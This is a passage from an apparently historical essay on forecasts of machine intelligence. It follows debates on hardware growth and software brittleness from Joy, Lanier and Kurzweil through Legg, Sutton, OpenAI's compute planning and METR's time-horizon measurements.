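Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, accepted more of Joy's premises than any of these critics but disagreed with him more completely. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) thought a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. Joy had projected the same increase for almost the same year. Lanier also thought software was in a terrible state, and said it "breaks before it bends". But he expected it to stay that way. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity if superintelligent robots ever set out to consume it. The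 future he feared was "a planet of helpdesks", in which nearly everyone would spend their working life looking after computers.

Lanier's conclusion depends on software remaining brittle on machines a million times faster, while Joy's depends on software somehow becoming able to think even though it remains unreliable in most respects. Lanier had the easier case to make in 2000, because he was predicting more of what both men had seen throughout their careers.

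### What became of the molecular computer

Joy kept arguing his case in public, including against Moravec at a Stanford forum (Salon, 2000). By 2003, though, his hardware forecast sounded very different. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), a Wired interview conducted soon after he left Sun, Joy said that Moore's law had at least a decade to go "with conventional silicon", which would make computers a hundred times faster, and that better algorithms might raise this to a thousand. He thought Moore's law might stop holding around 2014, and he did not mention molecular electronics.

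Growth from 2000 to 2014 at 18 months per doubling gives a factor of about 650, far below a million. A personal computer in 2014 would be about 400 times slower than the brain, by Moravec's estimate, and still 40 times slower with Joy's extra factor of ten for algorithms. This put Joy close to the view he had held before he talked to Hasslacher, with the limit four years later.

Yet when Reiss asked about the essay, Joy answered that he stood by everything he had written. Reiss did not ask whether he still expected something to replace silicon, and he may have. His fears may also no longer have depended on it, because he talked mostly about terrorism and epidemics, and spreading a disease does not require a brain-level computer. Either way, the hardware projection had helped form his belief, but a much lower projection did not lead him to withdraw it. The criticism had not moved him much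 either, and he thought very little of it was well considered. He still had a low opinion of software, saying that personal computers now ran at 25 times the clock speed of a supercomputer of thirty years earlier, "and yet the software isn't 25 times better". He had drafted two books to follow the essay and was holding both back, the second because he was not satisfied with his own prescriptions.

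The molecular electronics Joy was counting on never replaced silicon in commercial processors, but silicon lasted longer than he had expected in either 1998 or 2003, so his projection looks better than the reason he gave for it. To be on course for a millionfold gain by 2030, computers had to be about 100,000 times as powerful by the start of 2025 as they were in 2000. The $999 graphics card that Nvidia released in January 2025 does 32-bit arithmetic about 140,000 times as fast as a personal computer of 2000 executed instructions, so by that measure Joy was slightly too cautious. In ordinary instructions, the gain is only about 750-fold, less than a hundredth of what his projection required.

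Joy still did not think that technology would solve the problem he had raised. In a later TED talk, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, he said that more technology could not fix a problem with managing technology. Companies were spending heavily on AI by the time the journalist Steven Levy interviewed him about his investments in batteries. In the passages reprinted in Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself*, Joy described a really big computer as "kind of like a time warp". He said a company could give Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, $100 million or even $500 million of computer time a year to do things that a phone might do ten years later. Joy had left out this advantage of expensive machines in 2000, when he counted the years until a personal computer would be fast enough.

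Levy also asked whether AI was a threat to humanity. "Funny, I wrote about that a long time ago," Joy said. He saw clear dangers in AI but now considered genetic engineering the really dangerous technology. He was working on clean energy, not closely involved with AI, and did not know how to slow AI down.

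## The dispute over software, 2000 to the present

Jaron Lanier and Bill Joy drew opposite conclusions from the poor quality of software, and the forecasters they had read soon had to defend their own assumptions about software. On 1 April 2000, the month Joy's essay came out, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy spoke. So did John Holland, who had proposed learning as a way to overcome brittleness in 1986, and John Koza, who invented a way of breeding computer programs.

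According to an attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), Hofstadter told the audience of 700 to 800 that he had deliberately invited no panelists who thought intelligence requires a biological brain. So when Holland and Koza doubted that anyone would have the necessary programs as soon as Kurzweil and Moravec expected, they were not objecting to machine intelligence in principle.

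### The Stanford symposium

According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Kurzweil argued that whenever one computing technology had reached its limits, another had replaced it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He said that by 2050, $1,000 would buy at least as much computing power as all human brains combined. He also suggested that something like Moore's law applied to software. Forecasting machine intelligence from hardware depends heavily on such a claim, and Holland asked Kurzweil to justify it. One listener recalled that Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

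Moravec argued more narrowly that more computing power would make robots reliable. His talk appears to be the one transcribed on organism.earth, though the transcript does not name the speaker. In it, he described robots of the 1980s that needed a specialist to program every route. Cleaning companies found it cheaper to pay someone the minimum wage to push the machine. Newer research robots used two-dimensional maps to navigate hallways, but they got lost or stuck about once a day. At 1,000 MIPS, a robot could map its surroundings in three dimensions about once a second, and Moravec estimated that it would then run for months between failures. He compared 1,000 MIPS to the nervous system of a guppy. By his estimate, a human brain has 100,000 times as much computing power.

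He expected that before 2010 a vacuum cleaner would be able to map the house by itself. A "universal robot", comparable to a lizard, might appear as early as 2010 and do any simple chore that someone had programmed it to do. A robot comparable to a mouse might follow ten years later, and later generations would model the world and reason about it. He expected the whole development to take thirty or forty years.

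The vacuum cleaner arrived nearly on time. In 2010, Neato Robotics released one that mapped rooms with a laser, but no company was yet selling a household robot with arms and a library of chores. Moravec was right that slow computers caused some of the unreliability, but he was talking about mapping, a problem for which he already had a working method.

Holland disagreed. He thought software took far longer than 18 months to become twice as effective. At that rate, it would have become about 650 times as effective between his 1986 paper and the symposium, and few users would have said they had seen that much improvement. But nobody on the panel had a unit for "effectiveness", so he and Kurzweil were both relying on impressions. Researchers later measured algorithmic progress on particular tasks, but those measurements do not cover software as a whole.

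Holland's better argument was that machine intelligence lacked a good theory. He compared it with fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades with little progress because, in his view, the theory was not good enough. He also thought that a lizard faces much more complicated problems than a chess or Go player. Moravec's own figures support Holland. Moravec had rated Deep Blue at 1,000 MIPS for anything other than chess, so a machine with the computing power of a guppy had existed since 1997, but nobody knew how to program it to do what a guppy does.

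Someone in the audience asked, as McCarthy had in 1976, whether people who knew in a hundred years how to create machine intelligence could run it on the computers of 2000. Kurzweil and Moravec both seemed to answer that those computers lacked the speed and the storage. Speed is a poor reason, because a slow computer could still show that the program worked. By Moravec's estimate, a personal computer of 2000, at about 400 MIPS, would need just under three days for each second of thought. Storage is a better reason, since Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 terabytes and a personal computer's disk then held perhaps a ten-thousandth of that.

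### Koza's brain-second

Koza's method, genetic programming, scores programs and breeds new ones from those that score better, as Hillis had done to get his sorting programs. Koza wanted to know how much computing the method needed to produce a result as good as a human engineer's.

Koza used a unit he called the brain-second. According to Kaplan's notes, it is based on 10^12 neural connections, each processing information in about a millisecond, for a total of 10^15 operations per second. The 10^12 looks wrong, since Kurzweil counted 10^14 connections. Koza reported that his experiments began to match human performance when each had one to three brain-seconds of computing, which takes 29 to 87 days on a 400-MIPS personal computer.

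This was one of the few measurements anyone offered in the dispute. It supports the view that computing power matters, because the same method gave poor results with less of it. Yet Koza's listeners considered him fairly cautious, because a single modest design took as much computation as, by his estimate, a whole brain performs in a second or more.

The number measures the computation needed to find a program, and running that program afterwards may take almost none. Kurzweil said that once his speech recogniser had learned to recognise speech, he could copy it as often as he liked. His point was fair, but somebody still has to do the search once, and the hardware projections of Moravec and Kurzweil had covered only the computation needed to run the program.

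Suppose, for illustration, that a mind requires a million designs like Koza's, each taking one brain-second of computing. A personal computer from 2000 would need about 79,000 years to complete the search, while a machine with Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would need about four months. Faster hardware would then solve the problem if someone could score each part separately and the parts worked when put together. Lanier argued that autumn that software parts usually don't work when combined.

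### Real computers and ideal ones

In his manifesto, published in September 2000, Lanier accused believers in an approaching machine takeover of confusing real computers with the ideal computers of theory, which do whatever their programs specify. Real computers break for reasons that people cannot always work out, and they are hard to improve because every new program has to fit the old ones. Lanier therefore doubted that anyone could infer from speed alone what a computer a million times faster would do.

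He proposed a "reverse Moore's Law", under which software becomes slower and more bloated as processors improve. His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour. On a far faster laptop, he now had to leave it running overnight. Lanier gave several reasons:

- Many algorithms need more than twice as much work when the problem doubles in size. If the work grows with the square of the amount of data, then a machine 100 times as fast with 100 times as much data takes 100 times as long.
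- The parts of a computer improve at different rates. His disk had grown faster than the connection to it.
- Large programs contain old code, and pieces that people wrote for different purposes clash in subtle ways.
- Planning ahead for later programmers is expensive, and Moore's law itself pushes companies to release new versions quickly.

In the indexing example, the delay comes mostly from the disk. The work of building an index grows only slightly faster than the number of files, so algorithms that scale badly can't explain much of the delay. Lanier also admitted that he was not being entirely fair, because speech recognition and translation had improved.

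Lanier then asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because it is inherently so. He thought this was the most important question about the future of humanity if the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec had any credibility. A better programmer (or a machine) could fix problems caused by human error, and faster progress might follow, but even a superintelligent programmer would face problems inherent to software.

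He had only "metaphorical support" for the second answer. Evolution has worked on living things for billions of years and remained slow. Software and organisms both consist of layers, and in every example he knew, the layers that change fast cannot change much. Germs become resistant to a new drug quickly but would take a very long time to turn into owls. So he did not expect a neural network running on the Linux operating system to grow until it had a moment of insight and rewrote Linux. He replied to people like Koza that, after more than a decade, researchers who evolved programs had some impressive isolated results but nothing that would improve software in general.

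Lanier's conclusion was more careful than his tone. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", but he left open the possibility that someone would make them. McCarthy would have agreed with that conclusion.

### The replies

George Dyson, a historian of technology, welcomed the bad code. In a reply quoted by McCarty (2000) in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, he recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had shown in 1956 how to build reliable systems from unreliable components. He thought it made no difference whether the unreliable part was the code or the hardware, and that lousy code was pushing computers to tolerate errors as living things do.

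Von Neumann's method used redundancy, in which several components do the same job and the majority output is used. This helps only if the components make different mistakes. If each of three components fails independently 10 per cent of the time, the majority fails only 2.8 per cent of the time. But if a bug makes a program fail on 10 per cent of its inputs, three copies of the program all fail on the same inputs, and the majority still fails 10 per cent of the time.

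The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom McCarty also quoted, wondered whether Lanier thought intelligent machines were impossible or feared that someone might build them. Dennett suggested that Lanier might mean a bit of both, that the enthusiasts are wrong but create something evil by trying.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, commented on 25 September 2000 that Lanier "turns out to be a closet Searlean". The philosopher John Searle holds that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding or consciousness. The label fits part of the manifesto, because Lanier refused to count computers among the beings that deserve empathy and admitted that this was a matter of faith. But he asked readers to judge his argument about real and ideal computers separately from that belief. One can think that a conscious program is possible and still doubt that anybody will get it to work.

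Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied at length and repeated Brooks's remark. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", being so absorbed in today's difficulties that one misses the trend. He wrote that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and could not believe that anyone would finish it in fifteen years. If their output had doubled every year, they would have finished in between thirteen and fourteen years.

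Genome sequencing is a good example of exponential growth surprising experts, but the genome's length was known, so anyone could calculate what fraction remained. Nobody could say what fraction of an intelligent program existed in 1985 or in 2001. Lanier (2000) had already made a related complaint in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, writing that bigger and faster computers do not imply that computer science is also improving exponentially. He also suspected Kurzweil of choosing points to fit his curves. Kurzweil answered that adding more points made the curves clearer. His points were prices and speeds of computing devices, so this answers the suspicion about the curves but not the complaint about computer science.

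Kurzweil responded to the charge of brittleness by pointing to complex software that hardly ever fails, such as the programs that land aircraft or monitor patients in intensive care. These are strong counterexamples to Lanier's claim that reliable, complex software is "essentially impossible". They are weaker evidence against brittleness in McCarthy's sense, because engineers make such programs reliable by limiting what the programs must handle and testing them heavily within those limits.

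He had an answer to the reverse Moore's law as well. Programs respond slowly because users keep asking for more features, and anyone who believed the old ones were better should try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. Speech recognition was his best case:

| | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
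| Time to train it to a user's voice | 3 hours | 5 minutes |

Vocabulary per dollar grew 10,000-fold in sixteen years, doubling about every 14 months. Hardware was improving at close to the same rate, and speech recognition uses a lot of computing power, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from better software rather than faster machines.

Kurzweil also estimated the rate for software alone. Drawing on forty years of programming, he judged that three or four people could by then do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year in the mid-1970s. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years and hardware price-performance about every year. This came close to conceding Holland's point, since six years is four times as long as 18 months. At those rates, programmers would become only about 28 times as productive between 2001 and 2030,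 while hardware price-performance would improve 500-million-fold.

He expected to close the gap by copying the brain's methods instead of relying on programmers. He thought thirty years was a conservative estimate for modelling its several hundred regions in detail. Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and speech recognition that used his models could pick out one speaker against background noise. Going from twelve regions to 300 in thirty years requires the number to double about every six and a half years, so the schedule was not absurd. However, hearing is among the better-understood functions of the brain, like the retina in Moravec's estimate.

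Kurzweil's remaining argument, the one that has held up best, was that software could grow more complex without "the brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems" if people used self-organising methods such as neural networks. His evidence was the genome. By his estimate it holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it produces a brain whose connections would take a million times as much data to describe. Most of the brain's complexity comes from growth and experience. A designer might likewise write a fairly small program and let it learn the rest. The comparison leaves out how long evolution took to produce those 23 million bytes, the kind of effort that Koza had tried to measure.

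Kurzweil also corrected Lanier, who had dated the machine takeover to about 2020. Kurzweil expected the hardware around then and the software around 2030, so his forecast did separate the two claims, though by only ten years.

### Kapor's bet, and Allen and Greaves

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on the website Long Bets, and the $20,000 stake goes to charity. The rules are much stricter than Turing's. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' median rating of how human it seems must be at least as high as their median ratings for two of the three people.

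Kapor's objection concerned how machines would learn, not how fast they would compute. Kurzweil was counting on machines to acquire much of their knowledge by reading, but Kapor thought that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning builds on it. He expected that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance test or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts, but he thought that long questioning would expose a machine without a body or a childhood.

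The bet was still open in October 2026, with about three years left. The test that GPT-4.5 reportedly passed in 2025 does not settle it, because those conversations lasted only five minutes. A program with a 97 per cent chance of getting through any five minutes without a revealing mistake would have only about a 48 per cent chance of lasting two hours. This calculation assumes that each five-minute stretch is independent, which is not true of real conversations, but it shows why a good short performance may not be enough. The success of language models has at least weakened Kapor's argument, since they learned a great deal about human life from text.

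In 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves revived the software objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, written for MIT Technology Review. Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had set up an institute for brain science and was funding brain research. He and Greaves argued that running existing software faster would not be enough, and that building intelligent software required first understanding human cognition scientifically. They expected progress toward that understanding to get harder, because each discovery about the brain would reveal more to explain, and they called this the "complexity brake".

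Allen and Greaves also thought AI programs were as brittle as ever. A chess program could not use its skill to play another game. The best programs for medical diagnosis contained detailed knowledge of the human body but could not infer that a tightrope walker would have a great sense of balance. McCarthy had made the same criticism of MYCIN 27 years earlier.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He accused Allen of a scientist's pessimism and again argued from the genome that the brain's design must be fairly simple, with the same structures repeated many times. He also cited a planning problem on which better algorithms had increased speed by 43 times as much as better hardware had. His main example of progress was IBM's Watson, which had won *Jeopardy!* that February. Watson had extracted much of its knowledge from some 200 million pages of text, so its engineers had not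 needed to write it all out by hand.

Watson supported both sides. It answered a far wider range of questions than any expert system, but Kapor had already allowed in 2002 that a machine might win at *Jeopardy!* When IBM tried to adapt Watson to cancer treatment, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million and shelved the project. Allen and Greaves were wrong that a scientific theory of cognition had to come first. Engineers built language models without one, and those models can explain why a tightrope walker has good balance. Kurzweil was also wrong, because he expected such software to come from copying the brain region by region.

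### Have learned programs escaped brittleness?

Current language models avoid the version of the problem that McCarthy described. Given the cholera case that MYCIN got wrong, a current model will mention rehydration because it appears in the texts the model learned from. The model can also handle exceptions to the rule that birds can fly, such as penguins and birds whose feet are in cement, without anyone having to list them.

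Lanier's argument about layers has also held up badly. The networks behind language models mostly run on Linux, the system he complained about. They changed enormously within a few years, while Linux changed little and did not have to be rewritten.

But being able to do a task is different from doing it dependably, and here the objection still has force. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed a measure that separates the two to some extent. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate that falls as the human time rises:

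P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate, which is h divided by 4^(1/k). Neither horizon measures how long the model itself works.

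| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | A little over an hour | About 11 |

The 2025 rows are METR's original estimates, while the last row comes from a newer set of tasks. In nine months of 2025, the 50% horizon of these models grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. The 80% horizon then more than doubled by February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had found that both horizons grew at about the same rate from 2019 to early 2025. Reliability is therefore improving, though from a much lower level, and the wide gap between the two horizons in late 2025 may be partly specific to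 a few models.

METR's estimates are very uncertain. Its 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty hours. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 137 to 214 minutes. By that spring the new tasks were also too easy to measure the best models well, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons is a clue to why it fails. If a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. For the last two models in the table, it is about eleven times as long. Given how many long tasks they complete, these models fail more short ones than a constant chance of failure would imply. This looks something like brittleness, with models failing some tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.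 The pattern could also come from the measurements, since the time a person needs is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

The horizons also do not distinguish between two ways a model can reach an 80 per cent success rate. It might succeed at each task four times out of five, or it might always succeed at four tasks out of five and never at the fifth. Trying again, or taking a majority vote as von Neumann proposed, helps only in the first case.

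Even 80 per cent reliability is far below what Kurzweil's aircraft-landing software achieves. Putting 99 per cent into the formula gives a horizon of about 36 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. These figures are not good evidence that the newer model is less dependable on very short tasks, because the slope of the curve comes mostly from tasks that take minutes or hours and provides little information about tasks that take seconds. METR would need many more tasks, with much cleaner timing and scoring, to measure the reliability Lanier asked for in 2000.

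## Researchers who planned by hardware, and researchers persuaded by working systems

While Lanier and Kurzweil argued about software, a few researchers assumed computing power would keep growing and planned their work around it. Some left dated records of what they expected. Other researchers gave hardware little thought until a program surprised them.

### Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010, has kept to nearly the same forecast since about 2000. He set it out most fully in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of 7 December 2009, when he was studying neuroscience at University College London. Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of a human mind) in 2025. His most likely year was still 2025, and his average was 2028. He now also gave a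 range, with 90 per cent confidence in a date between 2018 and 2036.

The post starts with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the past fifty years. Legg predicted that they would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and were heading for 10^20 before 2030. His first figure was nearly right, since the fastest machine of 2020 reached 4.4 × 10^17 and Frontier passed 10^18 two years later. The second looks too high, because the leading machine at the end of 2025 ran at about 1.8 × 10^18 on the same benchmark, and speeds would have to rise 55-fold in four years.

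But Legg's date no longer depended on this graph. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Supercomputers had passed Moravec's estimate for the brain several years earlier, so a forecast from hardware alone would have put machine intelligence in the past. Legg expected it in the 2020s because he thought scientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. The cortex was the hard part, but he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for it within ten years, without much help from neuroscientists. He hoped to spend most of the next year studying the candidates. He expected faster computers to help in the search and make inefficient algorithms usable.

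Kurzweil's influence is harder to judge. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg traced his forecast to reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2001. He said the book had convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, and that anyone who found algorithms that could use them would benefit. Yet around the end of 2010 he had dated the forecast to 1999. Either he made the forecast before he read the book, or he misremembered one of the years. In the 2009 post, he mentions Kurzweil only to say that he had always been "a bit sceptical" of the claim that the growth of computing was itself speeding up, though he now saw some evidence for it.

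Carl Shulman, who also studied the future of AI, objected in the comments that 90 per cent was a lot of confidence when people with similar knowledge disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right. He said the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

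Legg left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011 and added one that people could check sooner. He expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. No single system did all this by the end of 2019. Gato, from Legg's company DeepMind, came out in 2022 and could chat, describe images and control a robot arm.

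In December 2025 he still expected AGI in about 2028, according to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*. That profile describes the 2009 forecast as a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, which differs from the original in two ways. "Minimal" may be an easier standard than "roughly human level". The odds have also shifted a little. Legg later specified a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of late dates. Counting from 2010, the average wait is 18 years and the most likely one is 15. For this kind of curve,

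average / most likely = e^(1.5σ²)

so the spread σ is about 0.35. The curve puts the halfway point at about 2027 and gives a 57 per cent chance of AGI before 2028. About half of the probability still lay ahead in October 2026, so the forecast has not failed. It may be hard to settle, because Legg also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did.

There is good evidence that the forecast guided Legg's research, since he announced what he would study and why, but the evidence that it shaped DeepMind is weaker. In a 2009 proposal excerpted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he suggested a parent organisation that would back several promising AGI teams and drop those that made no progress. That strategy makes sense whether or not hardware determines when AGI arrives.

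### Sutton's advice to researchers

The books Legg recommended to his readers included a textbook co-written by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. In talks during the 2010s, Sutton gave human-level AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving. His 50 per cent date was more than ten years later than Legg's.

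*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gave the general argument for relying on hardware. Sutton wrote that most researchers had worked as if their programs' computing power would stay the same. In that case, the main way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But "massively more computation" becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it grows fourfold during a three-year project and a hundredfold in ten years. Sutton advised working on methods that can use the extra power, which in his view are search and learning.

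In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had put their own understanding into programs, and simpler programs that used more computation had eventually outperformed theirs. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things, because the world's complexity is "endless".

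This argument depends on the doubling time but not on an estimate of the brain's computing power, so it avoids the least certain number in Moravec's forecasts. A researcher can use it to choose between two projects, but not to predict whether human-level AI is ten years away or fifty. To give dates, Sutton therefore also had to judge how much computation and how many new ideas were still missing.

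Sutton's history is also selective. He chose cases in which a general method won, but general methods can also gain little from extra computation. Koza's genetic programming used all the computing power it was given and never came to dominate the field. A researcher in 2000 who knew only that search and learning would succeed could easily have chosen the wrong kind of search or learning.

Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week. He argued that the successful vision programs still depended on human ingenuity, now in the design of the networks and the labelling of their training pictures. The standard design, for instance, has a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the image. Brooks also pointed out that Moore's law was slowing. Brooks was right about vision, but the language models that followed supported Sutton's argument better, since they learned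 grammar, facts and translation from text that nobody had labelled for the purpose. Sutton deserves some credit for foresight, because he published the essay more than a year before GPT-3 made this hard to overlook.

### OpenAI's ten billion dollars

OpenAI's founders used a forecast of computing needs to plan their organisation. They announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued the others over its conversion to a for-profit company, and they published many of the founders' emails in response. The emails show that Ilya Sutskever, the research director, gave much more weight to hardware within a year and a half of the announcement.

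In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas" (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). He couldn't tell whether computers were also too slow. He said large clusters of machines were worth having, but they "play a less important role". This was close to McCarthy's position. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever still listed several missing ideas, but he now expected researchers to find them if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days. He thought slow computers might have caused every past failure. Moravec had made much the same argument in 1976.

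The emails also suggest what happened in between. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores and that adding more improved the results. He attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments quickly. In July he wrote that Google had used a hundred times the usual computing power to design an image classifier, and that Facebook had trained a network on 256 graphics processors at almost 256 times the speed of one.

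Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar account at the trial in 2026. In The Verge's live coverage, Lopatto and Lawler (2026) quote him as saying that the first Dota bot ran on 16 cores, that the team doubled the number every week, and that the bot became twice as good each time. The team kept expecting the improvement to taper off. The account is tidy for a nine-year-old memory, and "twice as good" is hard to define for a game. But the June 2017 email supports the main point, that OpenAI's founders began planning around hardware because they had watched a program improve as they gave it more computing power.

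Sutskever then made a projection. He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of between 10,000 and 100,000. A doubling every 18 months would have given a gain of only six to ten. In as little as four years, he wrote, an overnight experiment might use enough computation to produce AGI, "given the right algorithm", and finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. That put the hardware in 2021 and AGI between 2023 and 2025. He thought the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The same email made several predictions that are easier to check:

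| Prediction of July 2017 | Due | Result by that date |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware ten times faster each year | 2021 or 2022 | Nvidia's leading chip became about eight times faster between 2017 and 2022 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | No |
| A proof of a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | No |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | No |
| Convincing chatbots that would not pass the Turing test | July 2020 | Partly, with GPT-3 in June 2020 |
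| A complete defence against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) | August 2017 | No |

The hardware prediction was inaccurate because it focused on chips. Companies increased the computation in their largest experiments much faster than chips improved, mainly by buying more chips. OpenAI acted on the part of the forecast about this growth in computation.

There is no sign that the $10 billion came from a comparison with the brain. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) says that early in 2017 the company's founders "began calculating how much compute an AGI might plausibly require", but does not say how. Sutskever's email mentions the brain only to explain why neural networks can run on many processors at once. It contains no count of neurons or synapses and no figure for the total computation. Someone may have used such a figure in a calculation that OpenAI has not released.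 By July 2019 Brockman was telling the Financial Times that OpenAI hoped to run a model the size of a human brain within about five years, but that does not show how he and Sutskever had reasoned in 2017.

The estimate did change OpenAI's fundraising plans. Its founders first thought of raising $100 million, then announced $1 billion in commitments. By August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever feared that a data centre alone would cost $100 million, according to an email summarised in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). They also considered merging with Cerebras, a start-up designing very large AI chips. In November, Brockman wrote in private notes, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), that Musk had warned donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion. OpenAI discussed raising that sum by selling a digital currency, then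 dropped the idea. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money and capped the first investors' profits at 100 times what they put in. That October, Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) quoted Brockman calling AGI "a really expensive endeavor" because of the computing it required.

OpenAI had a legal interest in this story because it was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that a jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, but that verdict did not require jurors to check anyone's estimate of the cost of AGI. The emails and notes are better evidence because their writers did not expect a court to read them, but they are not neutral. Sutskever was writing to OpenAI's largest donor, and Glitchwire's *What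 OpenAI saw in Cerebras* reports that Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, both invested personally in Cerebras in 2017.

The forecast explains why OpenAI's founders wanted a structure that could raise billions, but not why negotiations were so urgent in 2017. OpenAI needed the $10 billion for later years. In his notes, Brockman put its needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Competition with Google and the fight over who would control the company explain more of the urgency.

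Sutskever's estimate was probably too low. Brockman testified that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Сега's *Мъск искал да вземе $80 млрд. от OpenAI за колония на Марс*, a Bulgarian report that relies on Reuters. That is five times Sutskever's upper limit in a single year, and Brockman told the same court that AI was about 80 per cent of the way to AGI. The two sums are not quite comparable, because Sutskever was estimating the cost of building the first AGI and much of the $50 billion pays for serving customers.

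Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla in 2017, went further than Sutskever or Sutton. In a January 2018 email, reprinted in AI Singapore's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), he wrote that he strongly suspected computing power would be necessary "and possibly even sufficient" for AGI. He argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that anyone could copy a published improvement almost at once. The second point is a reason for a company to compete on hardware, but it doesn't show that hardware is sufficient, because all the laboratories, including the one with the most computers, could be missing the same necessary idea.

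### Hinton and the hundred trillion connections

Geoffrey Hinton, who once taught Sutskever, had worked on neural networks since the 1970s. In 2015, The New Yorker reported that when Nick Bostrom asked Hinton when AI would arrive, he answered, "No sooner than 2070." In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, and that he no longer thought so. That week he posted a new estimate online of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

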